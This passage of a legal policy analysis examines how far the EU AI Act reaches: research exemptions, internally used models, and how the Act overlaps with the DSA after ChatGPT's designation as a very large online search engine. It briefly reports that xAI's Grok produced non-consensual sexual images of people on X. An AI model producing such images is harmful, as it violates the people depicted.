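Article 2(8) further limits the Act's scope by excluding research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) also excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".

AI companies do a lot of research, so the definition of "scientific" matters a great deal. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, and Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for the boundary. Under REACH, work is scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production in a pilot plant is product development. By analogy, training a small model to deceive people in order to study deception would be scientific research, and using an internal model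 to speed up work on the next commercial one would be product development.

Judges could follow the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, instead of the comparison with chemicals. Pistillo notes in passing that the GDPR defines scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. Under that definition, a model built only to automate AI research might fall outside the Act. Judges would still have to apply the word "sole", so a model that also helped the sales department would not qualify.

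The table applies these rules to some likely cases, assuming that the model is a systemic-risk model unless stated otherwise.

| Internal use | Does the Act apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model screens applicants for jobs in the EU | Very probably | It affects people's rights |
| A model runs part of a service that EU customers buy | Very probably | It is essential to a service for others |
| Engineers in the EU use a coding assistant to build the next commercial model | Probably | The research is product-oriented |
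| Researchers train a small model to deceive, only to study it | Probably not | The sole purpose is scientific research |
| Staff test a new model before anyone uses it for other work | Probably not yet | Article 2(8) excludes testing at this stage |
| Staff in the United States use a model that the company never offers in the EU | Unclear | The Act might apply if staff in the EU use the results |

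The dispute matters less for a model that the company later sells in the EU, because the Code already requires a signatory to manage that model's risks during development. The Act's reach is most doubtful for a model that the company keeps for itself.

The Code's drafters also tried to cover models that companies use only internally. They defined "use" to include use by the signatory, and Measure 4.2 applies to use as well as release. But the Code is a way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. If Article 55 does not apply to an internal model, the AI Office would have little legal basis for enforcing the Code's rules on it. California's lawmakers avoided this problem by naming internal use in the law.

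### A chatbot inside a search engine

Recital 118 of the AI Act deals with models that a company builds into a very large platform or search engine. Because the company already has to manage systemic risks under the DSA, its corresponding duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled". The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

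ChatGPT is now a prominent test case for the recital. In October 2025, the Commission suggested that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into a service that the Commission had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. On 31 August 2026, the Commission went further and designated ChatGPT itself as a very large online search engine, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

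Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users for the search function, more than three times the threshold. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. These duties include independent annual audits and data access for vetted researchers, two of the main things the AI Act's negotiators had left out.

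OpenAI could argue that the DSA covers the risk of ChatGPT helping someone make a nerve agent, because the DSA covers illegal content and public security, and that the AI Act's duty to assess this risk is therefore presumed fulfilled. If this argument is right, some of the companies with the most users could avoid much of what the Code took from company safety frameworks, because the DSA doesn't require capability tiers, a safety margin or a halt to development.

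Complying with the DSA probably would not relieve OpenAI of most of its AI Act duties for the model behind ChatGPT. The DSA concerns the risks of a service, so an assessment of ChatGPT need not cover the systemic risks that would arise if someone stole the underlying model or removed its safeguards. The AI Act's presumption of compliance also applies only to "corresponding" duties, and the DSA has no equivalent of the duties to evaluate a model, report serious incidents and protect its weights. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other developers, whose products are not part of the search engine. The presumption might save OpenAI some duplicate work on elections and fundamental rights, but not much else.

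Hacker and colleagues worry that even this limited presumption could encourage companies to assess the model and the platform separately. They point to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. The model made the images and the platform could spread them, so an assessment of either alone would miss much of the harm. They propose that platforms consider how AI changes their existing risks, that developers consider how a platform could amplify their models' mistakes, and that both look for risks that arise only from the combination.

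The Commission's proposal for a Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to laws including the AI Act, favoured the DSA. According to the same paper, one of the proposal's recitals would leave advance investigations of these hybrid services to the Commission's DSA team. That team knows platforms well, but it would need help from the AI Office's safety staff to judge a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

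Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT. One is how to treat the same mistake under both laws. If ChatGPT's search function gives voters the wrong date for an election, OpenAI has to consider that risk in its DSA assessment. But in the Model Report for the underlying model, it could exclude the risk from those it has to manage by explaining that older models made such mistakes more often.
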